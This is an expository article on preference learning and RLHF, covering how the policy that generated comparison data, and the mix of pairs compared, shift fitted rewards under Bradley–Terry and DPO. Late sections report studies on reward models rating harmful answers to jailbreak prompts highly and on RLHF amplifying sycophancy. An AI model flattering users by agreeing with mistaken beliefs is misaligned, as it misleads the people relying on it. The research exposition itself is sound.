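# How the policy that generated comparison data distorts what preference learning infers

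## How comparison data are made and what is inferred from them

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a goal from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Engineers use it where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Early work applied it to video games and simulated robots. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 made it widely known as a stage in training chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

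The behaviours that people compare are produced by some existing system, such as a half-trained robot controller, last month's version of the chatbot, or another company's model. Each of these is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy over texts, since it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). People can compare only the behaviours that the policy produced. The standard methods fit a model to their judgements without accounting for which policy produced the behaviours. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it distorts the result badly.

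### Two comparisons from start to finish

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes in a full run, and a *segment* is a stretch of a trajectory. The program showed a person pairs of segments as video clips, each one to two seconds long. Hopper's controller began with random settings, so the first clips showed more or less aimless movement. The person could pick the better clip, call a tie, or decline to compare, and the program discarded the pairs the person declined. A neural network learned from these judgments to score movement. The controller was trained to raise its score, and the next clips came from the improved controller. After 900 judgments and less than an hour, Hopper could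 flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

The judge can also be a program. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese chatbot with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on example dialogues. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and a larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded them, for most prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The best answer became the preferred one and the worst the rejected one. For the prompts graded on helpfulness, the team kept a pair only if the best grade was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst, and if neither answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. Together with a smaller set from safety questions, this left 154,561 pairs, on which the team then trained the same chatbot.

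The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the compared behaviour. For language models, it is also called the source model. The *target policy* is the one being trained or evaluated. In the Japanese case, the two start out identical, and training then moves the target policy away from the behaviour policy. For Hopper, the behaviour policy is a succession of policies, because the scoring network is trained on all the verdicts collected so far, including those on the aimless early clips.

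A lot of chatbot data is less closely connected to the target. *DCRM* (2025) sorts the common public datasets by whether both answers come from the same source, and notes that some datasets choose the preferred answer by ranking the models, so the "stronger" model's answer always wins. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes collecting answers from both outside models and the developer's own. The preferred answer is the highest-scoring one from any of these models, while the rejected answer always comes from the developer's own.

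The *comparison distribution* is how often each pair comes up for judgement, whatever the verdict. It depends on both the behaviour policy and the selection rule. The Japanese filter keeps the extremes of what the chatbot wrote. Christiano and colleagues' program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the person those on which its scoring networks disagreed most.

### From verdicts to scores

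The usual link between verdicts and scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that every item has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent and a lead of 4 gives 98. For a robot segment, $r$ is the sum of the rewards at each step. For a chatbot, $r$ is one number for the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

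Fitting the model means choosing $r$ so as to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. In practice $r$ is a neural network, the *reward model*, and training minimises the log-loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the model gives 88 per cent to the answer that won, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if that answer lost, it adds 2.13. Only differences count, so adding 5 points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues made one amendment. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, since people slip now and then even on obvious pairs, and under that assumption no prediction can rise above 95 per cent.

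The behaviour policy enters this loss implicitly, through the average $\mathbb{E}$ over the recorded pairs, so pairs that occur more often get more weight.

### Two routes to a policy

On the older route, the reward model becomes the goal of reinforcement learning. The target policy produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. For language models the usual objective is

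$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training began. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the target has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty stops the policy from drifting too far from the answers on which the reward model is accurate. This reasoning assumes the standard recipe, in which the starting model also wrote the compared answers, so staying close to that model means staying close to the data. With borrowed data, the policy can stay close to the starting model and still be far from the compared answers.

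Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Write $g(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log g(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

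where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log g(x,y^+)-\beta\log g(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference, so the predicted chance of the recorded preference is 50 per cent for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, that chance rises to two thirds with $\beta=0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues used.

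This loss also omits the behaviour policy, unless that policy is the reference. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference to imitate the preferred answers, which brings the reference closer to that model.

Reinforcement learning and DPO also depend in different ways on the policy that generated the comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the reward model must score text that the target model writes during training, which no judge has compared. DPO trains only on the recorded answers, and the probabilities of all other texts change as a side effect. Lambert's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in head-to-head studies. One suspected reason is that DPO and its relatives learn from answers written by older or other models.

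### One step or many

How much a recorded behaviour reveals about its policy depends on the kind of problem. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\,\big[\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,T(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\big]\,\big[\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,T(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\big]\cdots$$

that is, the chance $\rho_0$ of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the chance $\pi$ that the policy picks that action and the chance $T$ that the world responds with that next state.

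When a chatbot answers a single prompt, the environment adds no randomness, because the next state is always the text so far plus the token just written. One can therefore treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, as DPO does. Such a one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-by-token formulation common in reinforcement learning for language models reduces to the same problem.

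In a multi-step problem with random transitions, the outcome depends on chance as well as on the policy. A foot may slip, or a dropped object may roll the wrong way. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that a poor policy will sometimes reach a good state by luck and an optimal one will sometimes reach a bad state, so the outcome of a segment is uncertain evidence of the policy's skill. Conversations are an intermediate case. A single answer is one step, but the model does not determine what the user types next, and Lambert notes that one can model a multi-turn chat as a longer problem.

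Robot clips differ from chatbot answers in their end points too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, rebuilt DPO token by token. With deterministic transitions, their algebra gives the total reward of a stretch from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$ as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_k)$$

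where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $V^*(s)$ is what it would still collect from state $s$ onwards, net of the penalty. Two answers to the same prompt share $s_0$, and after the last token nothing is left to collect, so both $V^*$ terms drop out of the comparison. Christiano and colleagues' clips generally began in different states and could stop in mid-movement. There the terms remain, and the DPO loss does not carry over to such clips as it stands.

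### Offline and online data

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) defines an offline learner as one that has a fixed set of pairs with verdicts, and an online learner as one that adds to the set during learning. In each round, the online learner samples one answer from its current policy and one from some other policy, obtains a verdict and stores the result. Hopper learned online. The Japanese chatbot learned offline, even though it had written all the answers itself, so an offline learner's data may record its own behaviour or another policy's.

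Many projects mix the two. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with an assistant and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used a single early model. Another 52,000 used a system that typically drafted 16 replies and sent the one with the highest reward-model score. The last 22,000 came from RLHF-trained models, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks to add more replies at the sparse upper end of the quality range.

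To test what happens without fresh comparisons, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training and let the policy keep learning from the resulting reward model. The results were poor. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy had since moved on to situations that those clips did not contain.

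Fresh data take more resources to collect, though. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of data pipelines, offline sets require few resources but train a policy on answers it would seldom write, while online collection requires constant generation and can become unstable when the policy's own samples are bad.

### Why the source might not matter

In theory, the behaviour policy need not affect which preferences are inferred. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that if some score function in the fitted class reproduces the true preference probabilities, then minimising the Bradley–Terry loss recovers those probabilities on practically every pair in the data. This is because a function that fits every pair exactly is the best one however the pairs are weighted. Suppose one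 laboratory takes its answers mostly from a weak model and another takes them mostly from a strong one. Under that condition, if both datasets include the same pairs, in whatever proportions, and the judges agree, both laboratories infer the same preferences with unlimited data.

The source of the comparisons affects how quickly the learned scores become accurate. In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues held the true scores fixed and varied how they drew the rejected items, from almost always bad ones to almost always good ones. At both extremes, the comparisons connected the items poorly and accuracy suffered. For example, if judges compare $A$ only with $B$, and $C$ only with $D$, no comparison links the two pairs, so a flexible model can raise or lower one pair's scores relative to the other's without fitting the data any worse. Good connections did not guarantee accuracy,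 because items with nearly equal scores are still hard to order.

The conditions are hard to meet. The Japanese chatbot's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens allows about $10^{529}$ different strings of 100 tokens, but there are only some 155,000 compared pairs, so anything inferred about other strings depends on generalisation from those pairs.

The baseline fails in four known ways. First, when no model in the fitted class matches the true preferences, the fit must be wrong somewhere, and the mix of compared pairs determines where. Second, when the comparisons omit behaviour that the target policy later produces, the scores for that behaviour are guesses. Third, when segments come from policies of different skill and there is no record of which policy produced each segment, a model can wrongly attribute a weak policy's bad results to chance, an error that Cho and colleagues call *likelihood mismatch*.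 Fourth, when an answer's source reveals whether it was preferred, as in the TeleChat recipe, where an outside model's answer can only be the preferred one, a model can fit the data by identifying the source and learn little about which answer is better.

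## How the mix of compared pairs shifts the fitted reward

*Misspecification* means that no score function in the fitted class matches the true preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show exactly how the mix of compared pairs affects the errors under misspecification. They split the Bradley–Terry loss into one part that depends on the scores and one that doesn't.

### The loss as a weighted average of errors

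Take all the comparisons of two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt $x$. Let $\omega$ be the share that $y$ wins with unlimited data, and let $q=\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ be the share that the fitted scores predict. The average log-loss on these comparisons is $-\omega\log q-(1-\omega)\log(1-q)$. This equals the entropy of the verdicts, which measures how unpredictable they are, plus the KL divergence

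$$D(\omega\,\|\,q)=\omega\log\frac{\omega}{q}+(1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero if $q=\omega$ and positive otherwise. The scores affect only this term, so averaging over all pairs gives

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=C+\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\big[D(\omega\,\|\,q)\big]$$

where $\tilde P$ is the comparison distribution and the constant $C$ collects the entropies. (This form assumes that nobody compares an answer with itself.)

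If some $r$ brings the divergence to zero on every pair, the average is zero under any weights, so the behaviour policy doesn't affect the fit. If no $r$ does, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the best compromise favours the pairs that appear often. A pair that never appears has no weight, which is the problem of coverage.

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Answers have length 1, 2 or 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so people like the middle length best. The fitted reward is $\theta$ times length, which can only rise or fall steadily. People prefer length 2 to length 1 in 73 per cent of comparisons, and length 3 to length 2 in 27 per cent. The fitted model predicts the same figure, $\sigma(\theta)$, for both, because in each pair one answer is one unit longer. The best single prediction is the weighted average of the two true figures.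 If 80 per cent of comparisons are 1 against 2 and 20 per cent are 2 against 3,

$$\sigma(\theta)=0.8\times0.731+0.2\times0.269=0.639,\qquad \theta=\log\frac{0.639}{0.361}\approx+0.57$$

With the shares swapped, $\theta\approx-0.57$, so the same tastes produce opposite rewards. A policy trained on the first reward would write answers of length 3, and one trained on the second would write answers of length 1, neither of which is the length people like.

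At $\theta=+0.57$ the divergence is 0.02 on the common pair and 0.28 on the rare one, so the model fits the common pair closely and the rare pair poorly. A terse source model would supply mostly comparisons of 1 against 2, and a wordy one mostly 2 against 3. Comparisons of 1 against 3, on which people split evenly, pull $\theta$ towards zero. If these make up half the data and the other two pairs stay in a four-to-one ratio, $\theta$ is 0.11.

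Giving each length its own score solves the problem, because the fitted class then contains the true reward and every mix of the pairs leads to 0, 1, 0. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Importance weights, which make some recorded pairs count for more, would only replace one compromise with another.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory by altering a set of synthetic preferences so that no scores could match them exactly, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. The scores learned from 131,072 comparisons came close to the best-fitting ones both with and without the alteration. However, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the alteration, compared with 2.8 points without it.

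### When scores can match the preferences

The Bradley–Terry model strongly restricts how preferences can combine. If people choose $A$ over $B$ at odds of 2 to 1, and $B$ over $C$ at 3 to 1, they must choose $A$ over $C$ at 6 to 1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that exactly fitting scores exist if and only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. Preferences can therefore violate the model without being circular. If $A$ beat $C$ at only 2 to 1, no scores would fit exactly, even if everyone agreed on the order.

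One way of building a dataset guarantees that the model holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that it is enough to draw the preferred answer from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected answer independently from another, $p_-$. The fitted score is then the log-density ratio

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. An answer that has probability 2 per cent under $p_+$ and 0.5 per cent under $p_-$ scores $\log 4\approx1.39$. Conversely, for any preferences that fit the model there is some dataset of this kind with the same preferences. Independence is not necessary, however. If one policy writes both answers and a judge chooses between them according to Bradley–Terry, the winner and the loser are not independent, yet the model holds. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for example where someone made the preferred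 answer by editing the rejected one.

The source of the answers drops out of the fitted reward only if a judge would give the same verdict on the same two answers whoever had written them. Suppose instead that a strong model writes all the preferred answers and a weak model all the rejected ones, each independently. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, but the score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given text. Replacing the weak model changes the reward, because the "true" preferences $\omega$ in such data come from the two models, not anyone's taste.

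### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is correct, the mix of pairs affects how many comparisons it takes to learn the scores. The *margin* of a pair is the true difference between its two scores. The fitted scores put a pair in the right order as long as the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin. *Connectivity* governs how large that error is. Pukdee and colleagues define it as

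$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f-g)}$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over the score functions in the class, $\Delta f$ is the difference in score that $f$ gives to a pair, and $Q$ is the distribution of answers on which the scores will have to work. The variance is taken within each prompt. The formula searches for two score functions that disagree a lot on the answers in $Q$ but hardly at all on the compared pairs. If such functions exist, $\lambda$ is near zero and the data cannot tell them apart. The theorem states that, for any threshold $k$, the share of pairs in the right order is at least the share with a margin above $k$, minus a penalty proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda)$. The penalty shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

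In another version of their 16-item test, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins. When comparisons were few, accuracy rose substantially, mostly on the pairs whose scores had been closest. They also tuned the choice of rejected items to maximise $\lambda$, which improved accuracy only where the margins were already large.

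Neither quantity protects against misspecification. In the length example, with the three lengths equally common in $Q$, $\lambda$ is 1.5 whatever the shares of the two adjacent pairs, but the reward still changes sign. Connectivity controls how fast the fit settles on a compromise but does not indicate whether that compromise is good.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on four public datasets. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using the internal features of an existing language model, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

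| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but performs better than the two sets that emphasise safety, and connectivity is a plausible reason. The evidence for this is weak, because PKU-SafeRLHF performs no worse than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and the four sets differ in many ways besides their pairs.

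### When the policy cannot express the reward

In the length example, the fitted class was too simple by construction. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, argue that the class DPO fits is normally too simple as well. In DPO, the policy implies the reward, $\beta\log g(x,y)$, and the derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can express only some implied rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects the implied reward with the smallest total divergence from the true preferences, weighting each pair by the number of times it occurs in the data.

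Their example has three answers with true rewards 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number $t$. The policy gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-t}$, $e^{t}$ and 1. It starts at $t=0$, where all three are equally likely. The implied rewards, apart from a constant, are $-\beta t$, $\beta t$ and 0, so the policy cannot raise the middle answer's implied reward without lowering the best answer's.

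When nearly all the comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst, people prefer the middle one 73 per cent of the time, and DPO fits this by setting $\beta t$ close to 1. With $\beta=10$, the best answer's probability falls from 33 to 30 per cent and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. When all three pairs are equally common, $\beta t$ is about $-0.43$ and the best answer becomes more likely. If the other two pairs are equally common, the best answer starts to lose probability once comparisons of middle against worst exceed about 65 per cent of the data.

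Poor coverage does not cause this failure, since the starting policy writes all three answers equally often. A separate reward model that gives each answer its own score would avoid it. Such a model would learn the rewards 3, 2 and 1 from any mix of the three pairs, and reinforcement learning on those rewards would make the best answer more likely, even with the same crude policy. DPO therefore has a source of misspecification that the older method avoids. But a neural reward model also has limits, so the advantage is one of degree. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the policy constrains the implied reward less, and report that it consistently beats DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

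### When raters disagree

A reward model with a separate score for every answer can still be misspecified, because one set of scores may have to represent many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater applied. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the other answers.

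The restriction to equally likely pairs matters. If a source policy draws both answers independently, with probability $\mu(y)$ for answer $y$, the ranking follows a weighted count instead:

$$\mathrm{BC}_\mu(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

An answer gets a higher fitted reward for beating what the source policy usually writes. For the case of equal weights, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this equivalently as finding the answer's percentile among all the alternatives for each rater, then averaging over raters. Percentiles don't reflect how strongly raters feel. They also depend on which alternatives are available, and with a real source policy, those are the answers it writes.

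The paper's leading example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions in the United States. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the minority. Suppose the chatbot can explain the grant, cover something else, or give a vague answer. The well-off 80 per cent rank these "something else", grant, vague. The other 20 per cent rank them grant, vague, "something else". The grant answer always beats the vague one, but it loses to "something else" four times in five. With few vague answers in the data, "something else" scores higher than the grant answer. Once the source writes vague answers more than 60 per cent of the time, and the other two equally often, the grant answer scores higher, even though the students' preferences have not changed.

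Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked at hidden context in real data. In HH-RLHF, raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't show which criterion was used. The team tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 per cent for one trained on both. The team tried only one mixture, but other proportions would presumably give results between those extremes. They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and ranking answers by the bottom of the range. One version of this method lowered the rate for the model trained on both from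 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much such averaging can reduce users' average utility. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could give users to the average utility of the policy that the method produces. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $\kappa$ means more decisive choices.

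If the trained policy may move any distance from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most of order $\kappa^2$, regardless of how the source draws its answers. If the KL divergence from the starting model is limited, distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The proof uses three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. For example, let $\kappa=5$, and suppose that for 97 per cent of users $c$ is worth 1, $a$ is worth 0.2 and $b$ is worth 0. For the other 3 per cent, $b$ is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. On average $a$ is worth 0.19 and $b$ only 0.03, and $a$ beats $b$ in 71 per cent of direct comparisons. Against $c$, however, $a$ wins 3.2 per cent of the time and $b$ wins 3.6 per cent, because the minority strongly prefers $b$.

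If the source writes $c$ about 150 times as often as either of the others, nearly all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ comes from their losses to $c$, and the fitted reward puts $b$ above $a$. This ranking would be harmless if the trained policy could switch to $c$, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never writes $c$ and the KL limit keeps it that way, training moves nearly all the probability to $b$, and users get about a sixth of what $a$ would have given them. If the source had written the three answers equally often, the fitted reward would have put $a$ above $b$.

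The construction needs a source of answers that differs greatly from the starting model, as borrowed data can. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the starting model wrote the compared answers. They also find no bound in terms of $\kappa$ when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Dependent pairs are common in practice. They arise, for example, when the best and worst of four answers are selected, as in the Japanese chatbot's data.

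Another method escapes the problem. Nash learning from human feedback does not fit scores. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in direct comparisons. Its distortion is never more than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\kappa=5$. This holds for any mix of pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of coming up. No method can guarantee less if each user supplies only one comparison. In the example, Nash learning would choose $a$, since $a$ beats $b$ directly. These are worst cases with unlimited data, and they do not predict how large the loss is for a typical chatbot.

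### When raters miss things

A single rater can also produce preferences that no scores fit. Xing starts from the observation that some differences are easy to see, such as an incoherent answer, while others take effort, such as a subtle factual error. In the model, the log-odds of a verdict are

$$\ell=\eta+\alpha\,\Delta^*$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought, $\alpha$ is the attention that the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a habit such as favouring familiar formats. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that nobody noticed the difference. If $\alpha$ is the same for every pair and there are no such habits, the fitted scores are simply a rescaled version of the true ones. If $\alpha$ varies from pair to pair, the log-odds around a loop generally fail to add up to zero.

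When preferences are weak, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. Xing's example has three items with true values $A=2$, $B=1$ and $C=0$. The better item wins most comparisons in every pair, with log-odds of $\varepsilon$ for $A$ over $B$, $\varepsilon$ for $A$ over $C$ and $5\varepsilon$ for $B$ over $C$, because the difference between $B$ and $C$ is the easiest to see. If each pair gets an equal share of the comparisons, the fitted scores are $\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ for $A$, $\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$ for $B$ and 0 for $C$, so the reward ranks $B$ above $A$ even though $A$ wins most of their direct comparisons.

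The order of the fitted rewards depends on which items people compare and how often. If comparisons of $A$ with $B$ make up 60 per cent of the data and the other two pairs 20 per cent each, $A$ leads $B$ by about $0.29\varepsilon$. They tie when the share of $A$–$B$ comparisons is exactly half. Collecting more verdicts in the same proportions does not change these results. Xing proves that no method can separate value from attention and habit using verdicts alone, without further assumptions.

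The mix can also hide a bias that raters have. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why training on preferences can make chatbots more inclined to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted reward favours agreement by as much as the raters do, measured in average log-odds between agreeing and correcting answers. A counterexample shows that this can fail when the model does not hold. Answers $a$ and $b$ agree with the user, $c$ and $d$ correct the user, and the starting model writes them 10, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The raters favour agreement by 0.316, but when the starting model also supplies the pairs, the fitted reward scores agreeing answers 0.066 lower on average than correcting ones.

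That sign depends on the sampling. If all six pairs came up equally often and the preferences stayed the same, the average fitted reward, still taken over what the starting model writes, would be about 0.30 higher for the agreeing answers. The preferences in the example are strange, however, because they are strongly circular. Raters choose $d$ over $c$ 94 per cent of the time, $c$ over $b$ 64 per cent and $b$ over $d$ 98 per cent. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward must favour agreement whenever the raters' lean is large compared with the model's average error on such pairs.

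Real preferences seem to be much less circular. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could represent 4.2 per cent of the log-odds (in squared, weighted terms), compared with about 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant ($p=0.008$), though it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. The best scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that is sampling noise. Disagreement among voters could produce the same pattern as inattention.

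These votes rank whole models, and averaging each model's win rate over many prompts may hide larger misfits between individual answers. The test also gave each model its own score, so it could not detect the kind of error in the length example or in DPO, where the preferences are perfectly consistent but the fitted class is too simple to represent them.

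## Reweighting old comparisons for a new policy

If no reward in the fitted class matches people's preferences, the fit is closest on the pairs that come up most often. Ideally those would be the pairs that the target policy produces, since the reward model has to score that policy's behaviour. *Importance weighting* adapts old comparisons to the target policy without collecting new behaviour or new verdicts. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by an *importance weight*, the comparison's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

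### The weight of a compared pair

A record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. If a policy $\pi$ writes both answers independently and a judge compares them, the probability of the record is proportional to

$$P(x)\,\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)\,P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)$$

The average of any loss $\ell$ over the new policy's records equals a weighted average over the old policy's records:

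$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]=\sum P_{\text{new}}\,\ell=\sum P_{\text{old}}\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}}\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell]$$

Most of the ratio cancels, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

$$w=\frac{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)\,P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)\,P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

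The probability of the prompt cancels because both policies face the same prompts. The probability of the verdict cancels because the judge sees only the two texts and would choose between them in the same way whichever policy had written them. If it didn't cancel, we would need to know it in advance, but it is what the reward model is supposed to learn. The remaining terms are the probabilities that each policy assigns to the two texts, which anyone who has both models can compute.

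For a robot's full trajectory, the probabilities of the starting state and the world's responses also cancel, leaving the product of $\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the steps. The weight for a clip that begins mid-run also includes the ratio of the new policy's probability of reaching the clip's first state to the old policy's. This ratio is usually hard to estimate.

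The formula also assumes that every pair of answers goes to the judge. This is not true of the Japanese chatbot's data, because the team kept only the best and worst of four answers. Let $m$ be the chance that a random answer's grade falls between the grades of the two in question. Selection makes that pair $6m^2$ times as common as two independent draws would (ignoring ties and the later filters), so the correct weight is the ratio above divided by $6m^2$. Without this correction, pairs with very different grades would get too much weight.

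### How much data the weights leave

In the length example, the fitted reward rises by 0.57 per unit of length when 80 per cent of comparisons are between lengths 1 and 2 and 20 per cent are between 2 and 3. If the new policy would produce the opposite mix, comparisons between 1 and 2 get a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and those between 2 and 3 get $0.8/0.2=4$. The fitted reward then falls by 0.57 per unit, just as it would with new comparisons in the new mix.

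Reweighting lowers the log-loss on the new policy's pairs from 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.65. The reweighted reward still can't peak at length 2, which people like best, because the fitted reward is a straight line whatever the weights.

The price is noise. A standard measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

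which estimates how many comparisons from the new mix would give the same precision. Here the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $0.8\times0.25^2+0.2\times4^2=3.25$, so the effective sample is $1/3.25$, or about 31 per cent of the real one. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the 200 between lengths 2 and 3 carry 80 per cent of the total weight.

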